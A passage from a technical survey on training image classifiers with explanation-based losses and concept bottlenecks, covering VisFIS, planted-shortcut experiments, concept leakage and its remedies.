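Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism of the earlier methods and looked for one that would pass the placebo test. They added four terms to the task loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when only the marked regions are visible.
- **Uncertainty:** it should spread its probability evenly over the answers when only the unmarked regions are visible.
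- **Invariance:** unmarked regions should have attribution scores near zero.
- **Alignment:** the attribution scores should resemble the human ones.

Only invariance and alignment score the explanation. Sufficiency and uncertainty train the model directly on altered images.

The researchers used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly, while GQA and VQA-HAT use ordinary photographs. The researchers changed the mix of questions between training and test, and chose settings using validation data that resembled the training data. They left out VQA-HAT's yes/no and number questions. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, with the changed mix.

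| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no marks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

HINT and SCR had no clear advantage over training without marks, as we would expect from Shrestha and colleagues' account. VisFIS had a clear advantage but lost it when the marks were random, so the information in the human marks must have mattered.

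The size of that contribution is harder to judge because, on CLEVR-XAI, random marks left accuracy 3.5 points below ordinary training. The 10.5-point gap between human and random marks therefore overstates the benefit. The 4.7-point lead of human marks over hiding random regions is a fairer estimate. Most of the harm came from the sufficiency term, which, with random marks, trains the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer.

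Ying and colleagues also randomised the marks for one term at a time, leaving human marks for the other three. Accuracy on CLEVR-XAI fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency marks were random, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. For invariance it was 44.2%, no worse than with human marks. Invariance is the term most like the 2017 gradient penalty, so there was no sign that this part of the method needs human knowledge. The drop for alignment suggests that scoring explanations can help, although the random marks may have caused some of that drop by doing harm. Researchers tested these objectives again in 2026 on data with planted shortcuts.

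Ying and colleagues also offer a reason why plausible explanations are a poor guide to accuracy. They sorted 4 million test predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful the explanation was, which they measured by keeping or removing the top-scored regions. For the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation fully matched the human marks, and about 12.5% when it matched them least. For unfaithful explanations, agreement with the human marks had almost no relation to accuracy.

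This is a correlation, as they acknowledge, and easy questions might produce both correct answers and sensible explanations. It also concerns single predictions, and across whole models, average plausibility was only weakly related to accuracy (correlation 0.14, margin of error 0.19). The complete VisFIS model had the highest accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, but its explanations agreed less with the human marks than the ordinary model's did. A developer who wants to use plausibility as evidence must therefore first show that the explanations are faithful.

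### Hints about objects missing from the input

Reich and Schultz (2024) object in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that earlier tests gave these methods little chance to work. The models they discuss receive only an object detector's description of the image, and the detector makes mistakes. If it mistakes a cow for something else, a hint to look at that region cannot teach the model to recognise cows. Only about 30% of the GQA training questions they used came with all the relevant information. The usual method matches human marks to detected regions by position alone. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6 had the right content.

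They corrected the descriptions in the training data, matched the marks by content as well as position, and tested on questions where the detector had found everything relevant. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on shifted GQA tests, compared with the same model trained without marks.

| Method | Usual conditions | Corrected conditions |
|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.4 points | +1.6 points |
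| SCR | −0.3 points | +1.8 points |
| Attention training | −0.9 points | +3.6 points |
| VisFIS | +0.9 points | +6.3 points |

This weakens any general conclusion from the random-hint experiment. If many human hints pointed to badly described objects, they were already partly random, so it is less surprising that fully random hints worked as well. But the objection does not restore the original claim for HINT and SCR, because random hints matched their published gains of 7 points or more under the usual conditions.

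Reich and Schultz did not include a random-hint control, so some of the improvement under corrected conditions could again be a side effect of the extra loss. One of their comparisons gives some evidence that the marks themselves matter, since more accurate marks should not help if the marks are irrelevant. With corrected descriptions, VisFIS reached 68.8% when they matched marks by content and 66.4% when they matched by position alone. For HINT and SCR, however, the difference was less than a point, and the GQA results have no error margins. HINT also lowered accuracy in a second type of model even under corrected conditions, and on VQA-HAT the corrections brought no consistent improvement.

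In a second paper that year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz question the accuracy tests. They checked whether each answer relied on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, a standard model answered 36% of the questions correctly without good grounding and 14% correctly with it. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a network has started using the image, or that equally accurate networks trained with human and random hints use it equally well.

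Reich and Schultz instead change the relevant object in the image's description, such as from a cat to a dog, and ask the same question. The standard model got 16% of these altered questions right, and few of its correct answers lacked good grounding. Training on corrected descriptions raised its accuracy to 64% without any explanation term in the loss. Reich and Schultz did not run HINT, SCR or VisFIS on this test. Testing them with both human and random marks would show more directly whether the human marks make a model use the image.

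## A 2026 test with planted shortcuts

The VisFIS method of Ying and colleagues combines four terms, two that train a model on altered images and two that score its explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers with one term at a time to find out which kind changes what a classifier relies on. They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they could measure how much each classifier used them.

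### Clothes pasted onto photographs

Each image shows an item from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothes, shoes and bags, on a background from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier sorts the items into ten categories. The researchers resized and rotated each item and pasted it at a random position, so they knew exactly which pixels belonged to it. They used those pixels as the rationale.

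They made three versions of the dataset, each with a different shortcut:

- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper-left corner goes with the class, much like the metal token on an X-ray.
- **Background:** each class tends to appear on one kind of photograph.
- **Colour cast:** a tint that goes with the class covers the whole image, as might happen if hospitals used different scanners.

In three versions of the training set, the shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. A fourth version had no shortcut. With ten classes, a random cue would match 10% of the time.

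The researchers trained two kinds of network, a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer already trained on the large ImageNet collection. The results below are for the ResNet18 unless stated otherwise. The transformer's accuracy followed the same pattern but started higher, which left less room to improve.

### Altering the images or constraining the map

Each network minimised the task loss plus λ times one of these terms:

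| Term | What it asks of the network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the item when everything else is hidden | cross-entropy(f(x_item), y) |
| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when the item is hidden | KL(f(x_rest), uniform) |
| Invariance | Keep the attribution off everything except the item | Σ_i a_i(1 − m_i) |
| Alignment | Make the attribution map resemble the outline | 1 − cos(a, m) |

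f gives the class probabilities and y is the correct class. In x_item, the average background colour replaces everything outside the item. In x_rest, a circle covers the item, because a hole in the item's shape would reveal its class. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The outline m is 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere, a_i is pixel i's share of the attribution, and cos is 1 when two maps have the same pattern.

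Sufficiency and Uncertainty alter the training images, while Invariance and Alignment act on the gradient map for the correct class.

Since a_i is a share, a network can't lower the Invariance term just by shrinking all its gradients, as it could with the 2017 penalty. But it can keep the shortcut and lower the term by increasing its gradients on the item. For example, if the gradients add up to 6 on the patch and 2 on the item, the term is 0.75. If training raises the item's total to 18, the term falls to 0.25, although the network is just as sensitive to the patch.

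### Four measurements

Dembinsky and colleagues first measured behaviour by testing accuracy on images in which the shortcut was random. As on Decoy MNIST, a network cannot do well on this test just by ignoring the shortcut.

They also compared accuracy on the item alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone. This is an independent check for Invariance and Alignment, but less so for Sufficiency, which trains the network on the same kind of item-only image that the test uses. A network could improve on that test partly by getting used to plain backgrounds, so the first measure is better evidence for Sufficiency.

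They measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell on the item, using six explanation methods. Training had targeted only one of these, the plain gradient map.

The last measure is faithfulness, which they tested by replacing pixels with the average colour in order of attribution, in steps of 5%. The score is

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

M_i is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the highest-scored pixels, and 0 otherwise. L_i is the same for the lowest-scored pixels, and n is the number of steps. A faithful map gets a high score. The cubed factor makes early steps count most, so with 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.17.

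### Better maps and better behaviour came from different terms

Ordinary training made the networks use the shortcuts, as the researchers had intended. As a shortcut became more reliable, accuracy rose on test images that shared it and fell on images where it was random. The networks relied especially heavily on the patch. Even when it matched the class in only half of the training images, the network did better on the patch alone than on the item alone.

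Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised average accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. The terms that alter the images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Sufficiency produced the clearest gains, while Uncertainty rarely helped.

Sufficiency worked best against the patch and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Hiding everything except the item removes both shortcuts. A colour cast remains because it also tints the item, and Sufficiency's gains against it were weaker and less consistent. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive on the tinted images, but their gains were still small.

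None of the terms helped noticeably when there was no shortcut to correct. Where they helped, the network often lost accuracy on test images that still had the shortcut, as we would expect from a network that has stopped using a helpful cue. Using all four terms together helped in some patch tests, but the gains from the separate terms were not additive.

Sufficiency changed behaviour the most but improved the maps only modestly. A developer who compared the four terms by their heat maps would therefore have preferred Invariance or Alignment.

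### Why the improvement depended on the explanation method

Plausibility improved most clearly for three of the six explanation methods: the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 64 noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients also averages gradients. Training that moves the gradient towards the item is likely to move these averages too.

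Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record how much the class score changes, improved less and not as consistently. A model can still use a part of the image where its gradient is small, so the weaker improvement under these methods suggests that some of the gain was specific to gradients.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found a more extreme case in networks that judge whether a film review is positive. They trained the attention weights in the last layer to match words that people had highlighted, and measured agreement as the chance that a highlighted word scores higher than another word. Agreement rose from 35.6% to 78.6% for the trained attention weights. They also used two methods that follow each word's influence through the whole network. Agreement rose from 59.0% to 64.5% for one and barely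 changed for the other, from 58.5% to 58.4%. The network had changed its last layer, but the layers below still combined the words much as before.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained on attention combined across all the layers and forced the explanation loss to stay low. This was much harder to satisfy superficially, and the second of those two methods now gave 76.9%. The training did change which words the network relied on, but the classification score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on new reviews and also fell on every outside dataset they tried.

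The last-layer training raised the average score on one outside set of film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1. It had barely changed what the network relied on, so the gain needs another explanation, as with the random hints. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the gain came from fewer training runs turning out badly.

### When the map moves further than the classifier

One of the networks that Dembinsky and colleagues trained with all four terms seemed to succeed. The patch had matched the class in 95% of its training images. After training, the network was more accurate when the patch was random or when only the item was shown, and less accurate when only the patch was shown. Its maps had also moved onto the item, but its faithfulness score fell under all the explanation methods.

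In their interpretation, the network did shift towards the item, but the map shifted more. For example, suppose the patch accounts for 80% of what drives a network's predictions and the map shows this correctly. After training, the patch accounts for 50% but gets only 10% of the attribution. The network has improved, but the map now hides most of its remaining reliance on the patch, so a developer who inspected only the map would think the problem was almost solved.

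The test itself may also explain part of the fall. A small patch can disappear in the first step or two, which carry the most weight, whereas removing an item of clothing may take longer. A correct map of the patch could therefore score higher than an equally correct map of the clothing.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the faithfulness score also fell where the shortcut was large. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the item, but faithfulness fell with all six methods. On the transformer, faithfulness rose more often than it fell. A change in this score is therefore poor evidence of whether the training worked.

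In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that maps improved more than accuracy, though they used no planted shortcuts or human marks. They trained networks so that flipping or rotating an image would move its attribution map in the same way. They argue that training two gradient-based maps to agree may still leave the network using different evidence for the two images, so they took their training target from a search for regions that were enough to support the network's prediction. On a transformer, the agreement between maps rose from 0.14 to 0.27. On two other networks, tested on a larger dataset, accuracy on transformed images rose by only 0.33 and 0.55 points.

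### How far the result extends

The images Dembinsky and colleagues used are much simpler than medical scans. The outlines are perfect, and the researchers can remove two of the three shortcuts without changing the item. Sufficiency might do less well where doctors disagree about which region matters, or where hiding the surroundings also hides useful evidence.

They also trained with only the plain gradient and kept λ at or below 1. The Invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, especially in the transformer, whereas Ross and colleagues had recommended making the two about equal. So the penalty may have been too weak to change behaviour much. However, Dembinsky and colleagues report that even small values of λ changed the maps, and that larger values had little further effect.

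For the main results, the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such images. Picking the best of five settings on the test itself also tends to exaggerate gains, so 1.6 points probably overstates the benefit of the attribution terms. All four terms had this advantage, so it is unlikely to explain the contrast between them. But the plausibility gains could have been more consistent if the researchers had chosen λ for plausibility.

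They did not compare the outlines with uninformative ones, but suggest doing so in future work. That comparison would show how much of the small gain in accuracy came from the location of the marks.

### Targets from physics

*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) did include misleading targets. Their network locates the tip of a growing crack in an aluminium sheet from measurements of how the surface has moved. An unguided network tended to highlight the path of the crack, where the measurements are noisy. The researchers used fracture mechanics to calculate how stress spreads around the tip, then trained the network's attribution map to match this stress field.

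The researchers used one version of the target that marked each point as high or low stress, and another that faded gradually. For comparison, they trained other networks to highlight the corners on the right of the image. They trained ten networks of each kind.

| Target for the map | Segmentation loss (lower is better) | Exactly one region marked, different specimen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 86% |
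| Stress field, high or low | 0.67 | 94% |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 67% |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 78% |
| Misleading, two corners, gradual | 0.72 | 85% |

The segmentation loss compares the network's prediction with the true position of the tip, on the side of the sheet the network was not trained on. Both stress targets gave a significantly lower loss than the misleading targets or no target. If we treat the one-corner target as a placebo, 0.03 of the 0.05 improvement came from the physics and 0.02 from other effects of the training. Talies and colleagues think even the misleading targets helped a little by drawing the network away from the noisy crack path.

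The last column is weaker evidence. It comes from an unlabelled specimen with a different shape and load, so the researchers could only count how often the network marked exactly one connected region. A network that marked one region in the wrong place would also pass. By this measure, the gradual stress target did worse than no target, although it is based on the same physics as the best target.

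The stress targets also made the explanations more faithful, while the misleading targets made them less faithful. This suggests that attribution training can work when the target describes evidence that determines the answer. An outline gives less guidance because it shows where the item is but not which features identify it.

### Learned masks and named parts

In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced human marks with a second network that learns to draw the mask. Their method, ALIGN, rewards this network when the classifier is confident about the part of the image inside the mask but not about the rest. The classifier then learns to make its attribution map match the mask, and training alternates between the two networks.

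The researchers trained classifiers on one of four photo collections and tested them on the other three. In 8 of the 12 combinations, ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training and three other explanation-based methods. In the remaining four, it was less accurate than ordinary training. Averaged over all 12, accuracy was 65.9% with ALIGN and 64.6% with ordinary training. When the researchers instead used masks from a general-purpose segmentation program, accuracy on images from the training collection was lower than with no guidance, for all four collections.

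The mask depends on what makes the classifier confident, so it could also preserve a shortcut. If a classifier recognised clothes by the coloured patch, a mask over the patch would get a high reward, and the classifier would then learn to highlight the patch.

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) report much larger gains on natural photographs. They had a language model list the visible features of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and used a segmentation program to find them. They then trained existing classifiers to place their attribution on these features, using only 1,500 images from half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points for the classes used in this training and 8.0 points for the others. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from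 unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, it rose by 6.1 and 6.5 points respectively.

Training used none of these test images and only half of their classes, so this is good evidence that behaviour changed. One network's ImageNet-A accuracy was 16.1% before the training and 24.1% after it, but only 19.1% when the penalty on background attribution was removed. Much of that gain evidently came from discouraging use of the background. It is less clear that naming the parts mattered. In another experiment, named parts gave 26.1% and masks of the whole object gave 24.1%, but the same network's score with named parts varied by more than those two points from one experiment to another.

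The bird classifier of Fel and colleagues improved even more. On the hardest combination of bird and background, its accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the attribution penalty, depending on how they calculated the attribution. To find the background concept inside the network, they used pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. The training images lacked such pairs, in which only the background changed.

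## Image classifiers that must answer through named concepts

Attribution penalties score a network's explanation, but the network can still compute its answer in some other way. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by making the explanation a step in the computation. Their image classifier first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "wing colour", and computes its answer from that list alone. A user can read the list to see what the answer depends on, provided that each concept's predicted value carries only the information its name describes. Researchers have since built a language model on the same idea.

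### Three ways to train the model

The model consists of two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The concept predictor g turns the image x into one value per concept, and the label predictor f turns those values into an answer. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then add a loss term that compares each unit with a human label. People therefore have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in the images the model classifies later. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

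- **Independent:** g learns to predict the human concept labels, while f learns to predict the answer from those same human labels. Only after training does f receive g's predictions.
- **Sequential:** g learns as before, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising L_task + λ·L_concept.

In joint training, the task loss also changes g, so the concept values can shift in whatever way makes the answer more accurate. As λ approaches zero, the penalty for failing to match the concepts disappears, and the model becomes an ordinary network.

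Koh and colleagues tested the models on grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts, and on identifying 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes.

| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, wrong | Bird attributes, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
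| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The knee figures are root mean square errors. An ordinary network has no concept values, so the researchers used a probe to read the attributes from its activations. Answering through concepts did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, and joint training kept most of the accuracy on the bird images.

### Correcting a concept

Unlike a heat map, the design also lets a person test how f uses a concept, by replacing a wrong concept value with the right one and having f recompute the answer. If f uses the concept as its name suggests, the answer should usually improve.

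Koh and colleagues simulated the person's corrections using the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results after all ten corrections, as we would expect, because f had learned from true values. Corrections also helped on the birds, though it took several to produce a large gain. But corrections made one joint model, trained on the X-rays with λ = 0.01, slightly worse. Its concept values matched the true concepts less closely, and f had learned to depend on those values.

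This test shows how f responds to the concept values, but not which parts of the image g uses to produce them. To test that, the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so g was trained on each attribute against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate it with any of them.

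That result is independent evidence that requiring the classifier to answer through concepts changed its behaviour. The error rate was still high, at 48%, and Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on how the test images differ from the training images.

### How a correct concept can carry the answer

Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common birds, A and B, and its only concept is "has wings". The concept is true of every image, so a classifier given only its true value could do no better than guess. But the model predicts the concept as a number, giving 0.6 for every image of A and 0.9 for every image of B. The classifier f answers "B" whenever this number is above 0.75, so every answer is correct. The concept predictions are also correct, because 0.6 and 0.9 both round to "yes".

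This is concept leakage. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible from the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

In the example, Λ = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The problem shows up if a person corrects "has wings" to 1 for every image, because f then outputs "B" every time and accuracy falls to 0.5.

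Joint training rewards this behaviour. A model that outputs 1 for every image has no concept loss, but it can only guess the class, so its task loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, per image. The leaking model has a concept loss of about 0.31, the average of −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.9, but its task loss can be close to zero, so its total loss is lower even at λ = 1. At λ = 0.01, the setting Koh and colleagues used for the birds, leaking adds only about 0.003 to the total loss.

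A model can also encode extra information across the values of several concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail", which apply to both cats and dogs. The model can still separate the two animals if g gives "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and does the reverse for dogs. A person reading the two values would see nothing wrong.

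Kalampalikis and colleagues found large leakage in a model that classifies pictures of clothes using eight broad categories as its concepts. One category, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so the true concepts allow an accuracy of only 60%. A standard jointly trained model got 96.7% of the concepts right but reached 91.2% accuracy, about 31 percentage points above that limit. As the researchers corrected more of its concept predictions, its accuracy fell to about 60%.

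The measure can miss leakage when the concept list is good enough to determine the answer. On the bird data, the true concepts identified the species with 100% accuracy, so Λ would be zero no matter how much extra information the concept values carried.

### The experiments that established leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays with only one concept at a time and compared each with a predictor given the true value of that concept. The table shows the errors for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

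| Training | Concept 1 | Concept 8 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well from the tenth concept alone as from all ten, although the true value of that concept predicts the grade poorly. The other models' accuracy with that concept alone was much closer to what its true value would allow. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

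They also drew heat maps to show which parts of the image g used to predict each bird attribute. The map for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg, even with independent training, and the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The researchers suspect that such maps may not suit these models. The labels may also be partly responsible, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore infer the leg colour by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

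Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak information even though g finishes learning before the task begins. They asked a model whether handwritten digits were odd or even, gave it two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so their true values allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

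The concept predictor g was not trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones. But its output for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so different digits get different values. The label predictor learned to use those differences. Leakage can therefore result from reporting a concept as a number, even when training does not reward the concept predictor for encoding extra information.

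In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needed. The model had to decide whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but its concepts covered only two of them. The signs of those two determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third quantity, and the true concepts predict it no better than chance. The best possible AUC from the true concepts is therefore 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999. The researchers could predict the sign of the missing quantity from either of the model's concept values with an AUC of about 0.75.

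*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that leakage is a form of shortcut learning. When a model must answer through named concepts, joint training can move the extra evidence into the exact values of those concepts.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the unrounded ones soft concepts. In the "has wings" example, the value becomes 1 for both classes and the leak disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with soft concepts, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

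Rounding usually lowers accuracy on useful tasks too, as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes. Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The concept list may lack information that the answer requires, and most models predict each concept separately, so they can't represent that an animal with scales won't also have fur. Soft models make up for both problems by leaking extra information through their concept scores.

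Havasi and colleagues represent such connections by predicting the concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. They also add a side channel, a few unnamed yes/no units that feed into f along with the concepts, to carry information missing from the list. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead let each class depend only on the concepts that people consider relevant to it. They also specify how the concepts relate to one another and optionally add a side channel. Their comparison shows the drawbacks of some of these changes.

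| Model | Clothes, accuracy | Birds, accuracy | Birds, concept accuracy | Birds, training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard soft model | 91.2% | 73.8% | 80.9% | 1 |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 52.3% | 67.0% | 94.2% | 14.1 |
| Specified connections | 57.1% | 71.1% | 85.7% | 2.4 |
| Specified connections and side channel | 92.4% | 72.9% | 86.8% | 2.5 |

On the clothing images, the model with hard concepts and the one with specified connections but no side channel both fell below the 60% accuracy that the true concepts allow, so neither shows leakage by this measure. On the bird images, predicting hard concepts in sequence made the concept predictions much more accurate, but it lowered classification accuracy by almost 7 points and took 14 times as long to train. Specifying the connections reduced these penalties, but it requires someone to know which concepts matter for which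 class.

The side channel restored accuracy on the clothes, but the original guarantee no longer holds, because part of the answer now comes from units that nobody has named. In the extreme case, f doesn't use the concepts at all, so correcting them doesn't change the answer. Kalampalikis and colleagues discourage this by switching off the whole side channel at random during training, which makes the model rely more on its concepts.

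Havasi and colleagues instead estimate how much of the relevant information the named concepts contain:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the information that the true concepts c give about the answer y, and I(y; c, x) is the information that the concepts and the image give together. A complete list of concepts scores 1. A list with only "has wings" scores 0, because it gives no information about whether the bird is A or B. A developer can tell from a low score that important concepts are missing. The model can also answer without the side channel when a user needs a full explanation.

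Side channels do not necessarily stop the named concepts from leaking. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to a jointly trained soft model, it did not reliably take over the missing concept, and the named values still carried information about one another. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding does not fully prevent leakage either. Even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured more about the digit images than the researchers had expected, because each combination of answers narrows down what the image could be.

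### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Margeloiu and colleagues had already written that joint training leaves no real bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) extends this criticism to the design itself. The concept loss ensures that each value contains enough information to predict its concept, but does not keep other information out. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. A model with ten concepts passes on only ten numbers, but the concepts may not explain its answer because those numbers can carry other information about the image.

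Their remedy is to penalise information about the image that remains in a value once the concept is known, written I(Z_j; X | C_j), where Z_j is the value for concept j, X is the image and C_j is the true concept. With the distributions they choose, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the model's value and a fixed target, 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. They also add random noise to the values, so tiny differences between images become hard to use.

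To apply this to the "has wings" model, we write its values as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The 0.6 for class A becomes 0.41 and the 0.9 for class B becomes 2.20. The concept is true for both classes, so both have a target of 3, and their squared distances from the target are about 6.7 and 0.6. The penalty disappears only if both values move to 3, where they no longer distinguish the classes.

The fixed targets also determine what value a person should enter when correcting a concept. In their bird models, Koh and colleagues gave f log-odds as input. Since no finite log-odds correspond to complete certainty, they entered the 95th percentile of the training values for "true" and the 5th for "false". Almudévar and colleagues object that if a value also carries other information, knowing the true concept does not determine what the value should be.

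A model that fully satisfied this penalty could not be more accurate than the true concepts allow. On the clothing data, it would lose at least 31 points of accuracy. Like rounding, the penalty reveals an incomplete concept list by lowering accuracy, but it does not supply the missing concepts.

### A sign of pain counted as a sign of health

A model sometimes learns to associate a concept's name with evidence other than what the name describes. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) trained a model to grade pain in photographs of sheep. Their first version combined the image with phrases from a clinical scale and produced fluent explanations, but removing a phrase changed the score for the predicted grade by only about 0.0001. They then built a concept bottleneck, in which the grade depends entirely on eight named states of the ears, eyes and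 nose.

In sheep, a nose tensed into a long V indicates severe pain, but only one of the 332 labelled noses had this shape. In twelve test images, the model assigned it to six of eleven noses. People had labelled all six as relaxed, and the model treated the long V as evidence of no pain. It had apparently learned some cue that is common in healthy sheep, and this cue appeared in the explanation under the name of a pain symptom. Rounding the values would not have helped, because the name was wrong.

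The pain grades did not reveal such errors. When the researchers trained the same model without concept labels, its concept accuracy fell from 80% to 11%, but its agreement with the true grades was 0.53, compared with 0.52 when trained with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Always naming the most common state would give a concept accuracy of 87%, but would miss every partly closed eye and rotated ear, both signs of pain. The model trained with concept labels recognised 59% of those eyes and 53% of those ears.

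### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the assumption behind these remedies that leakage is a fault. It argues that removing leakage entirely would make most of these models useless. Listing and labelling every relevant concept is expensive, and developers often don't know in advance which ones they will need. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage has a limit on its accuracy that more training can't raise. Few users would accept a large loss of accuracy to get an explanation free of leakage.

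He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the model's internal values must contain the information about the answer that the concepts lack (sufficiency). The information about each named concept must stay in the part that a correction changes (localisation). In the "has wings" model, one number holds both the concept and the class, so a correction erases the extra information. If a separate unit held the class information, a correction could leave it intact.

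To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, L_int, which is the task loss after every named concept is set to its true value. This trains the model to answer well after a full correction. He tested it on the birds with only 22 concepts, using a model that also had 500 unnamed units. He compared this model with an independently trained one that had no unnamed units.

| Measure | With unnamed units and L_int | Independent |
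|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

He then compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaking model uses its named concepts much as the independent one does, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

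These results show that leakage doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting concepts or impossible to correct, but they don't show that the named concepts account for most of an answer. Hundreds of unnamed units can have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight, and the 26-point gain suggests that they do.

The results also don't show what those units detect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may let in shortcuts, but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks. It is the main problem for a developer who adopted concepts to keep the metal token out of a pneumonia diagnosis. A test with shuffled backgrounds, like the one Koh and colleagues used, would show whether the extra accuracy comes from the birds or their surroundings.

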